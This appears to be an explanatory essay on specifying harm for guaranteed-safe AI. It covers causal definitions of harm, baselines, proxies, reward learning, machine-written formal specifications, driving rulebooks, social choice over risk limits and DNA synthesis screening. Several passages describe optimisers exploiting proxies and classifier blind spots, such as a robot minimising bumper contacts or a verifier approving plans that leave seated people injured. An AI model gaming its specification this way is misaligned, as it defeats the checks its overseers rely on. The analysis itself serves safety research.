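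Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2, the drug described above, also has a survival rate of 80 per cent. But treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived without it, whereas treatment 2 kills the 10 per cent of patients who are both robust and allergic. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

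Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second), so a system that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To make it prefer treatment 1, they subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives.

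Beckers and colleagues' definition gives a different result if all three options (treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment) are available and survival is the default. Of the 20 per cent of patients who die under treatment 1, four in five would have survived under treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients. Treatment 2 also harms 16 per cent, because four in five of those it kills would have survived under treatment 1. Richens and colleagues object that doctors don't usually call a medicine harmful merely because another would have worked better for that patient. A modeller could remove the other treatment from the list of alternatives, but the result would then depend on the choice of list, just as it depends on the choice of default action in Richens and colleagues' version.

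Harm aversion can differ a lot from ordinary risk aversion. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it for a refund of $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to whatever the investment earns. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is high enough. An assistant that penalises harm strongly enough chooses the trade, because the client can't end up worse off than if it had left her investment alone.

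The paper's central theorem concerns objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome, as those of standard machine learning do. The paper calls an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the person's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on which action the system takes. Under these assumptions, for every such objective, some change in how outcomes come about makes a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the system retrains after the change.

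The proof constructs two environments in which each action has the same outcome statistics in one as in the other. Two of the actions are equally good on average, but the first does more harm than the second in one environment and less in the other. An objective that depends only on the statistics has to rank the two actions the same way in both environments, so in at least one it fails to rank the less harmful action higher.

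Richens and colleagues prove that their harm-penalised utility never favours a strictly harmful action, but they assume that the system calculates harm from the true causal model. The two environments produce identical outcome data, so the system can't learn from those data which one it is in.

Where a causal model is available, the penalty can greatly reduce expected harm. Richens and colleagues applied it to a published dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the highest expected improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and a strong penalty (λ = 100) lowered it to 17.3. Near the optimum, a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the improvement. These figures depend on an assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses, and that assumption can't be tested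 in a trial that gives each patient a single dose.

### Pre-emption

Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved concepts. He considers pre-emption one of two especially serious problems. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so simply comparing the two outcomes implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

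Beckers and colleagues reply that the same puzzle arises for causation in general and has a known solution. Halpern's definition of causation lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we change the supposed cause. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Dalrymple and colleagues leave out this step when they simplify causation for their summary. A specification based on their simplified version would count a military drone's mistaken bombing of a refugee camp as harmless if rebels would have killed everyone there minutes later.

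Holding facts fixed can also make a decision count as harm when it seems harmless. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, one enemy sniper would have shot the soldier, and since he doesn't, another sniper does, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, and the officer's decision therefore counts as harm.

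Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by letting the modeller exclude certain causal paths. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, the modeller can ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and conclude that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets modellers tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with two stories that have identical equations. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Most people would say Alice harms Bob in the first story, but Richens and colleagues argue that in the relevant sense she doesn't harm him in the second.

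The two stories show that equations and utilities aren't enough to determine what counts as harm. Richens and colleagues separate the stories by choosing different paths, and Beckers and colleagues could separate them by choosing a lower default once Eve has captured Bob. Either way, a person has to choose. A court can choose after the event, but the writer of a safety specification has to choose in advance for every situation the system might face.

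### Failures to help

Bradley's second problem is how to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, yet hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions can avoid counting this as harm. Beckers and colleagues set Robin's default utility to his utility without the clubs, and Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs Batman's default action. If Robin had already paid for the clubs, both defaults would change.

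A default utility works less well when several people affect the same outcome. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but wouldn't have dared if Alice had given him a golf club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility has to be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, since giving him the club would have prevented the robbery. With default actions, the modeller can set Eve's default to not robbing Bob and Alice's to keeping her clubs. Eve then counts as harming Bob, but Alice doesn't, because she took her default action.

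Defining harm relative to a default action also raises a difficulty. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, not a judgment of what is right, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. This is a fair reply, but it means that "the system does no harm" is an incomplete specification unless the default action is stated.

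Whether an action counts as harm depends just as much on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a rescuer pulls a drowning woman out of a river and breaks her arm. If the model contains only "rescue" and "no rescue", the rescue did no harm. If it also contains a rescue without a broken arm, the verdict depends on the default. A manufacturer could exploit this by leaving options out of its model. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, which injures the driver, Bob, less than a collision would have. The manufacturer's model includes only these two options, so the manufacturer can argue that the car took the one that injured Bob less. Bob thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him, and adding this third option to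 the model makes steering into the fence harder to defend.

### Risks and large groups

Suppose the warehouse robot speeds past a worker with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting her, and misses. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, she isn't harmed, because her outcome isn't below the default. Richens and colleagues' formula also gives zero once we know the robot missed. But before the robot moves, the expected harm is 0.001 times the utility she would lose in a collision. People writing a specification have to use this expected value because they are judging a policy in advance. If they also want to count the worker's fright, or regard exposure to danger as bad in itself, they have to include it in the utility function.

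Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show in *Quantifying Harm* that when an action affects many people, adding up each person's expected harm can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers, and they discuss alternatives from decision theory. For example, a town of 100 people might have three possible plans. The first is certain to kill one particular resident, the second exposes each resident to an independent 1 per cent risk of death, and the third has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is one under each plan, so a limit on the sum can't distinguish between them. To do that, the specification's writers would need separate limits on the risk to any individual and on the chance of a mass disaster.

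### What a perfect trial cannot show

Suppose half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover in a very large and perfectly run randomised trial. The treatment makes no difference on average, but two very different populations would each produce this result.

| Type of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers neither way | 50% | 0% |
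| Recovers only with the treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the treatment | 0% | 50% |

In the first population the treatment harms nobody, and in the second it harms half of all patients. Mixtures of the two populations give every harm rate in between. Data from more patients wouldn't reveal the true rate, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

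In general, the share harmed is at least the recovery rate without treatment minus the recovery rate with it, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the share who recover without treatment or the share who fail to recover with it, whichever is smaller. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown, which is safe but can be very cautious. For the disease that kills half of untreated patients, the upper limit is 20 per cent for both treatments, so a specification that allowed at most 15 per cent would rule out both, even though the first harms nobody.

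Better information about individuals narrows the range. Suppose a genetic test divides the trial's patients into two equal groups. In the first group, 90 per cent recover with the treatment and 10 per cent without it. In the second group, these figures are reversed. The treatment then harms between 0 and 10 per cent of the first group and between 80 and 90 per cent of the second, or between 40 and 50 per cent of all patients. Doctors could then restrict the treatment to the first group. But nobody knows in advance whether such a test exists.

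This requires more of a world model than accurate predictions. A world model only has to predict what happens next for each state and action. If the state doesn't record each patient's type, the same model describes both populations in the table and doesn't determine the share of patients harmed, even if its predictions match reality exactly. The modeller can add patients' types to the state, but then she needs evidence about types, which no trial observes directly.

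Simulators don't solve the problem, because two of them can produce the same result for every trial but different amounts of harm. Within either one, the operator can measure harm exactly by rerunning the same simulated patient with the same random numbers and a different treatment. The problem is often smaller for machines, because an engineer can use mechanics to calculate fairly precisely whether a robot would have stopped in time if it had braked half a second earlier. Hidden differences between individuals matter most in medicine and in anything that depends on how people respond.

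### Doing nothing as a baseline

Ammann's example specification, which limits harm relative to doing nothing, can mean two things. It can limit how much the system raises the overall probability of a bad outcome. A good trial or an accurate world model is enough to estimate this increase, which is zero for the treatment with the 50 per cent recovery rates. It can also limit the probability that someone suffers a bad outcome she would otherwise have avoided, which for the same treatment could be as high as 50 per cent. The first version is much easier to verify, but it lets a system hurt some people as long as it helps as many others.

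Both versions require a definition of "nothing". For a new drug, it means no treatment. For a system that already runs part of the world, the possible definitions can differ enormously. Suppose an AI controller balances a power grid and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout in the next hour.

| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Chance of a blackout (invented figures) | Is the AI controller at least as safe? |
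| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the controller off without a replacement | 60% | Yes |
| Leave its last commands in force | 5% | Yes |
| Hand control back to human operators | 0.2% | No |
| Never have installed it | 0.1% | No |

The developer can pass the test by choosing one of the first two baselines. The same problem arises in Beckers and colleagues' self-driving car example, where a car that does nothing hits the obstacle, so almost any manoeuvre looks good by comparison.

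The result also depends on when "nothing" starts. Suppose the warehouse robot is rolling towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and needs one metre to stop. If "nothing" means leaving the last command in force, then rolling past the last safe braking point is the same as doing nothing, so it causes no harm by this measure. If the robot then brakes half a metre from the shelf, it hits the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second instead of 2, so braking counts as a benefit. Every command therefore passes the test even though the robot crashes. Comparing the whole shift with one in which the robot never moved would show the harm. But for a grid controller that has run for five years, the same comparison would require predicting five years of the grid without it, including the power stations companies would have built and the staff they would have kept.

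Once human operators have gone several years without practice, handing control back to them becomes more dangerous, so a limit set relative to their performance loosens without anyone changing it. Richens and colleagues' definition allows any policy as the default, so a regulator could instead choose the written rules that operators followed before the controller was installed. That baseline wouldn't drift with the operators' skills, but the world model would have to predict how rules unused for years would perform on today's grid.

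## Learned, proxy and machine-written specifications

Any causal definition of harm involves contested choices, so designers often look for something easier to specify. One option is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and usually rises and falls with harm. For example, the operator of the warehouse robot could limit how often its bumper registers a contact.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy may track harm well until someone tries to minimise the proxy. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at planning.

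A simple version of the law has a short proof. Suppose safety depends on several precautions that share a fixed amount of time. The proxy measures only some of them, and always improves when any of these gets more time. Any plan that optimises the proxy then gives the unmeasured precautions as little time as possible, because moving time from an unmeasured precaution to a measured one would improve the proxy.

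For example, the robot might have 60 spare seconds per trip. It can spend them slowing down at crossings, which reduces collisions, or stacking its load carefully, which reduces the number of boxes that fall on people. Without precautions, each kind of accident injures 80 people per million trips, and every ten seconds spent on a precaution halves the injuries from that kind of accident. The bumper registers collisions but not falling boxes.

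| Seconds at crossings | Seconds on stacking | Collision injuries | Falling-box injuries | Total per million trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.25 | 80 | 81.25 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Bumper contacts appear to measure harm very well if every robot so far has divided its time evenly, because both kinds of injury are then less common with more careful robots. But a robot that minimises contacts spends all 60 seconds at crossings, which quadruples total injuries.

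This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. The robot can meet a limit of 10 collision injuries per million trips by spending 30 seconds at crossings, after which the specification gives it no reason to take more time from stacking. Keeping the score between 0 and 1 isn't enough. If the score after t seconds at crossings were 1 − 2^(−t/10), it would never reach 1, so another second would always improve it.

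A limit removes only the pressure that comes from the specification. If the robot also tries to finish quickly, it will spend 30 seconds at crossings and none on stacking, as in the last row of the table. This causes 90 injuries in total, even more than minimising contacts would. To prevent this, the designer has to think of falling boxes and limit them too.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap when AI agents translated programming-contest problems into formal specifications. The agents could test their drafts only on examples that a correct specification must accept. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that accepted every such example, including hidden ones, for 77 per cent of the problems. It wrote specifications that also rejected every invalid input and wrong answer in the hidden tests for only 58 per cent. About a quarter of the specifications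 that accepted all the valid examples were therefore too permissive. The study didn't include agents that could also test whether their drafts rejected bad examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from optimising for the visible tests.

### Learning from people's choices

Designers could instead learn the specification from people. In reward learning, an algorithm observes people's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. If this worked, engineers might be able to prove that an AI system respects the preferences behind that behavior. But Dalrymple and colleagues cite results, including some by Joar Skalse and co-authors, showing that most kinds of data don't determine a unique reward function, even with infinite data.

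Suppose a worker sometimes crosses the warehouse's forklift lane and sometimes takes a longer route. A forklift hits her on 1 in 1,000 crossings. She may assign a penalty of 1,000 to being hit, or she may dislike the lane itself and assign a penalty of 1 to every crossing. The average penalty per crossing is 1 either way, so both reward functions rank all her possible plans in the same order, and watching her would not reveal which is right. If the company then buys faster forklifts, which hit people on 1 in 10 crossings, the average penalty rises to 100 under the first reward function but stays at 1 under the second.

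| Reward function | Average cost of a crossing, old forklifts | Average cost of a crossing, new forklifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 1,000 for being hit | 1 | 100 |
| Penalty of 1 for every crossing | 1 | 1 |

A system that directs staff around the building would keep sending them across the lane if it had learned the second function. Watching the worker after the change would reveal which function is right, but by then a forklift may have hit someone. A cautious designer could keep every reward function that fits the data and require the system to be acceptable under all of them, much as a credal set contains several probability distributions. The system would then avoid the lane, but it would also avoid anything else that any of the remaining functions penalises heavily.

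Reward learning also requires a model of how people's choices reflect what they want, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many algorithms are highly sensitive to errors in this model. Suppose the longer route takes an extra minute and the worker chooses each route half the time. An algorithm that assumes she knows the risk infers that a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit is as bad for her as losing a minute, so being hit is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. But if she thinks the risk is only 1 in 100,000, the correct figure is 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. Because she underestimates the risk by a factor of 100, the algorithm underestimates how much she minds being hit by the same factor.

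Dalrymple and colleagues note that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework related to Stuart Russell's agenda, has many of the same problems because the machine still needs a model of how a person's behaviour relates to her preferences.

### Neural networks inside a formula

Engineers can also use learning in a more limited way, by writing the formula by hand and letting neural networks define its basic terms. For example, a rule might require the robot to stay below 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is within three metres. Nobody can write a formula for "person", so a classifier trained on labelled images decides whether one is present. An engineer can then prove that the robot slows down whenever the classifier reports a person, but this doesn't show that the robot slows down for every actual person.

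The robot can break the rule near an actual person only if it violates the formula or the classifier misses her, so the probability of breaking the rule is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two failures. If the robot meets 200 people per shift and the classifier misses 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.2 per cent per shift, even if the robot is proved never to violate the formula. For a bound of 1 in 100,000 per shift, the classifier could miss at most 1 person in 20 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 60 million independent encounters without a miss.

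A planner can exploit errors in a classifier just as it can exploit errors in a world model. In a guaranteed-safe design, the verifier may use a classifier to decide whether a term such as "injured" applies to a state the world model predicts. If the classifier recognises injured people lying down but not those sitting against a shelf, the verifier will approve plans that leave people injured in the sitting position.

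Which errors are dangerous depends on where a term appears in the formula. If the robot has to slow down near people, missing a person is dangerous, while mistaking a coat stand for a person only slows the robot unnecessarily. If the rule exempts trained technicians, mistaking a visitor for a technician is dangerous. The engineer can therefore set the person classifier to report a person even on weak evidence, and the technician classifier to report a technician only when it is almost certain. This makes the dangerous errors rarer, but the robot will slow down more often.

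### How AI systems write and check specifications

AI systems can also write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates conflict. Most of the evidence comes from software, where language models turn an English description of a program into a formal specification.

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in her head. But she can provide examples that a computer can use to look for mistakes in the specification. A specification is too strict if it rejects a correct result and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. Weak specifications are more dangerous because a verifier can certify a faulty program against them.

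In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated method found the mistake. Such methods can change the output of a correct example and check whether the specification still accepts it.

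Other methods consult the user. TiCoder generates several programs from the user's request, finds inputs for which they produce different outputs and asks the user about the results. For instance, given two lists that each contain the number 2 twice, it might ask whether the answer should contain 2 once or twice. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

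Asking a second language model whether the specification matches the request takes less of the user's time. But a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards reading the specification as a description of sorting. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore had one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, accuracy was 88 to 93 per cent, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model that saw both the request and the specification.

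Giving the single model a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors, without the translation, achieved nearly half of this improvement. When the judge also saw the formal specification, the strongest judge gained almost nothing. Translating back may therefore become less useful as models improve. Some check is still needed, since all 182 faulty specifications in the Dafny language passed formal verification.

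### How often machine-written specifications are right

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark contains 581 contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 78 per cent of them. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 58 and 51 per cent, and three open models between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. A model that can write a program to solve a problem can still fail to specify the problem correctly. GPT-5.3 Codex had solved 153 of the 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification and the researchers had results for its ordinary code. When it judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. The agents had at most $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and larger budgets or newer models may give better results.

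Some studies report much lower figures, partly because of the tools they used. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, found that between 1 and 28 per cent of specifications passed, depending on the model. To pass, a specification had to come with machine-checked proofs that it accepted every correct example. The best AI prover couldn't supply these proofs for about 70 per cent of the specifications written by human experts, so many of the machine-written ones may have failed because of the prover's limits. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open models with four prompting strategies. With the best strategy, 8.6 per cent of specifications passed an automated check. None passed with the other three, because of file and module errors.

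A high acceptance rate from a verifier can be weak evidence that programs do what the user wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent tied their proof to a predicate or function from the specification. The test for this link looks only at the form of the code, so it doesn't show how many of the other programs were wrong.

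A model given existing code may also copy the code's mistakes into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models written requirements and 1,403 programs, of which 903 were wrong. Verification against a faithful specification should fail for every wrong program, but some specifications were too weak to reveal the error, and others described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

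Good test examples seem to help find defects in machine-written specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2 per cent of 110 programs within eight attempts, and the paper reports that the tests exposed all defects in the specifications. Specifications written by human experts need such tests too. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes how researchers disabled the protection against processing the same request twice in IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system. The system still passed verification because its specification had never required that protection.

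Success rates would probably be lower for specifications of physical harm, and harder to measure. A contest problem has exact inputs and outputs, official answers, and contestants who look for cases that break each other's programs. No comparable collection of right answers exists for "never injure anyone". Engineers can test a specification in a simulator, but a rule that ignores falling boxes will pass every test if boxes never fall in the simulator. Lahiri regards even ordinary software with side effects and many interacting parts as an open problem. Even if each of a specification's 50 rules had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 61 per cent.

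### Ranked driving rules

Designers can avoid a general definition of harm by writing rules for a single application. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook, a format that Andrea Censi and co-authors described in 2019. Each rule scores the car's behaviour, for example by how many seconds it spends on the wrong side of a line, and a priority order determines which rules matter more. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, a car that can't stop in time for a fallen cyclist should cross the line to avoid her.

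A strict ranking can make the car useless. If the highest rule is to minimise the probability of hitting someone, the car should stay parked whenever driving adds even a one-in-a-billion risk, because no lower rule can outweigh it. A fixed limit on the risk per journey avoids this, since the lower rules can then decide between the options that meet the limit. The order may also leave some rules unranked, such as protecting passengers and protecting pedestrians. If they conflict, the rulebook doesn't determine which takes priority, so the designer has to rank them or accept either outcome.

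Like Sanjit Seshia's specifications, the rules apply to the whole car. The world model, rather than the rules, then has to account for the difficulty of recognising pedestrians, by including limits on how often and for how long the cameras miss one.

A rulebook also covers only the harms and situations its writers considered. A car can obey every rule while blocking the entrance to an ambulance station, and thousands of rule-abiding cars can fill a residential street because it is the quickest route. For situations outside the planned scenarios, Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system that maintains a smaller core specification, but a core rule such as "stop safely" would be dangerous on a railway crossing.

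Some researchers have proposed much broader conditions that would be sufficient for safety, such as that the AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world. This condition might suit a system that only answers questions, but it wouldn't work for a robot whose job is to move shelves.

### Who decides the acceptable risk

Someone still has to choose the limits in a well-written specification. The warehouse operator accepted a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 per shift, but her staff are the ones who might get hurt. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks, and wants mathematical methods for combining their views even when information about them is incomplete.

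The questions have to be concrete enough for people to answer. If a company runs 1,000 robots for 700 shifts a year each, limiting the chance of a collision to 1 in 10,000 per shift allows an average of 70 collisions a year, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows seven. People may find it easier to choose between these totals than between the two probabilities. But their answers may not reveal everything that matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that the preferences people express, their welfare and their overall moral judgements can differ. A worker might accept a risky shift for a bonus and still believe that no employer should offer that deal.

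Combining the answers is fairly simple when the only question is where to set one limit. If everyone prefers limits closer to their own ideal, the median ideal beats any other limit in a majority vote. Combining answers is harder when a specification trades several harms against each other. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that no one person dictates the result and that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

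ARIA funds six teams on the social side of Ammann's programme. One of them, led by Markus Brill, works on combining safety preferences. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, including Brill, ask which options a society should permit, rather than which is best. They argue that an option needs enough support and shouldn't place a disproportionate burden on a minority. It also shouldn't be permitted over some people's objections when everybody accepts an alternative.

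Under the minority rule that Dong and colleagues propose, a group that makes up 30 per cent of voters can block an option if all its members reject it and each prefers more than 70 per cent of the options to it. For example, ten households might vote on five plans for cutting power during a shortage, one of which cuts off three households with medical equipment first. The other seven households accept this plan, so it would pass if it needed only 60 per cent support. But the three reject it and rank it last. They prefer the other four plans, or 80 per cent of the options, so they can block it.

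Dong and colleagues favour a variant in which a minority's power to block an option also depends on how many people approve of that option. They tested several methods on five datasets about elections, ethical evaluations of AI systems and moral decisions. Methods that lacked one of the three protections in theory also violated that protection in the data. These results are only indirect evidence of how well the methods would set a machine's risk limits.

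The result can also depend on who draws up the list of options. If someone adds five slight variants of the harmful plan, six of the ten plans are harmful. The three households can block a plan only if they prefer at least eight others to it, so they can block at most two of the six. The other four can still pass with the support of the same seven households, unless everybody accepts a different plan.

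## A worked case: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Several companies sell DNA made to order. A researcher sends in a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and a machine builds the molecule. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says that online ordering has sped up vaccine development but could also let someone with bad intentions do outsized harm. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI would like to prove that the machines can't make anything dangerous, and critics use the same example to argue that such proofs are infeasible.

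### The proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA screening as a possible application. Their world model describes the relationship between molecular structures and disease. Their specification is to reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that may damage human health, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. An AI system would verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative bound for each sequence.

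Some sequences fall under both halves of this specification. For example, manufacturers put the gene for human insulin into microbes to produce a medicine that keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose of insulin can kill. The specification therefore requires the machine both to accept the gene and to reject it. To resolve the conflict, someone has to decide how likely and how serious a harmful use must be before it outweighs the benefits. The risk also depends on who orders the sequence and why, so a model of molecules and disease isn't enough to calculate it.

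### Three claims about the machine

"The machine can't make dangerous DNA" can mean at least three things, and they need very different world models.

| Claim | World model | Specification | Is a proof conceivable today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It makes nothing on a fixed list | The machine | A comparison of two texts | Yes for the software, but harder for the hardware |
| It makes nothing similar to a listed sequence | The machine and, for similar function, the biology that links sequence to function | A distance formula or a trained classifier | Only that the machine obeys the formula or classifier |
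| It makes nothing that could cause harm | The machine, the human body, the spread of disease and the customers | A definition of harm | No |

The first claim is easy to specify. If the software approves an order, the order contains no sequence from the list of forbidden sequences. AI agents already verify programs of this kind. An engineer can also prove the property for every possible list at once, so experts can add a sequence later without a new proof.

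A proof about the machine's physical output also requires a model of the hardware, to show that the machine builds only what the software has approved. This raises the unsolved problems of tampering and faulty manufacture that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. Neither proof involves any biology. Experts need biology only to write the list of dangerous sequences, and if they leave one out, the machine will make it even though the proof is valid.

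The second claim, about similarity of structure, covers more sequences. The engineer can define a distance d between sequences, such as the number of letters that differ, and require the machine to reject any order within distance k of a listed sequence. This is still arithmetic, so a proof is feasible. But choosing k requires a judgement about biology, and distance is only a proxy for danger. A rule with a small k may miss dangerous relatives of a listed sequence, while one with a large k blocks harmless sequences that researchers need.

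Similarity of function is closer to what people care about, but nobody has an exact formula for what an arbitrary sequence does in a living cell, so software has to predict it, often with a trained model. As with the robot's person classifier, an engineer could prove that the machine rejects every order the predictor flags, but not that the predictor flags every sequence with a dangerous function.

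The third claim can't be checked against a list. A reader commenting on Andrew Dickson's 2024 post about formal verification compared it to proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Programmers can prove that their own software behaves as intended, but to prove that it never damages another system, they would need to know every way that system can fail. The reader thought the problem would be much harder in biology, because a server at least has exact code that anyone with a copy can run.

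### Dickson's objection

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that the third claim is far beyond current science, even for a single kind of harm. He considers whether a virus with a given genome would harm people. He thinks the only way to predict this precisely is to simulate the virus and a human body together over several years.

He compares this with a 2022 simulation that he thinks was perhaps the most advanced cell simulation of its time. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of activity in a single cell of about 2 billion atoms. They chose a "minimal cell", which is much simpler than a human cell, to make the problem manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

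A year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating a whole body for one year would therefore take almost 10¹⁸ times as much computation as the 2022 simulation, even if every human cell were as simple as the minimal cell and no cell affected another. If available computing power doubled every year, closing this gap would take about 60 years. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Dickson notes that a multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

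Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who offered the bet about an unpickable lock, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving a piece of DNA is safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". His main reason is that biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. More computing power wouldn't solve this, because a simulation can't include a mechanism that nobody has discovered.

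Dickson's figures show that an exact simulation is out of reach, but a safety proof doesn't always need one. Engineers can prove that a beam will hold a load without simulating its atoms, because simpler laws bound how far it bends. Likewise, a simplified model of the body could support a valid guarantee even if it overestimated harm, as long as it never underestimated it. But biologists have no comparable law for what an unfamiliar sequence can do in a body. A model that allowed for everything they don't know would have to treat almost every new sequence as possibly dangerous, so the machine would reject most of the research it was built for.

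Another reader objected that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that even a 1 per cent chance of producing a bioweapon would be far too high. He also suspected that guaranteeing safety with only 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as detailed a simulation as guaranteeing it with almost 100 per cent confidence. This seems right for probabilities derived from a model of the body. Researchers can estimate failure rates with much less effort by testing, but those estimates apply only to sequences like the ones tested.

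### Did the proponents mean only the narrow claims?

A third reader accused Dickson of attacking a proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues hadn't made. The reader said they had proposed narrower checks on whether someone is using a machine to make something harmful, and quoted a passage where they list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among tasks that don't require complex specifications.

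That passage supports the reader's interpretation, since "certain pathogens" suggests a list. But later in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues give a fuller example that covers any substance that could damage human health, which is the third claim. They say their examples range from applications that are feasible now or soon to more ambitious ones, but they don't say where DNA screening belongs. So Dickson was responding to something they wrote, though not to the most defensible version of it.

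Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper also used broad wording. It described a future in which AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and DNA machines wouldn't run without a proof of safety. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro said people were getting the implication backwards. He said he and Tegmark meant only that when a system really has a safety property, it is worth making the proof explicit. They weren't claiming that formal methods could find the rules for any safety property someone might want.

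Omohundro agreed that nobody can yet determine automatically whether a sequence is harmful, and suggested a simpler safeguard. A government body or research committee would cryptographically sign the sequences it approves, and the machine would make only those. This replaces the list of forbidden sequences with a list of permitted ones. The proof is about as easy as for the first claim, but the machine now rejects every unapproved sequence, including dangerous ones that no expert has thought of.

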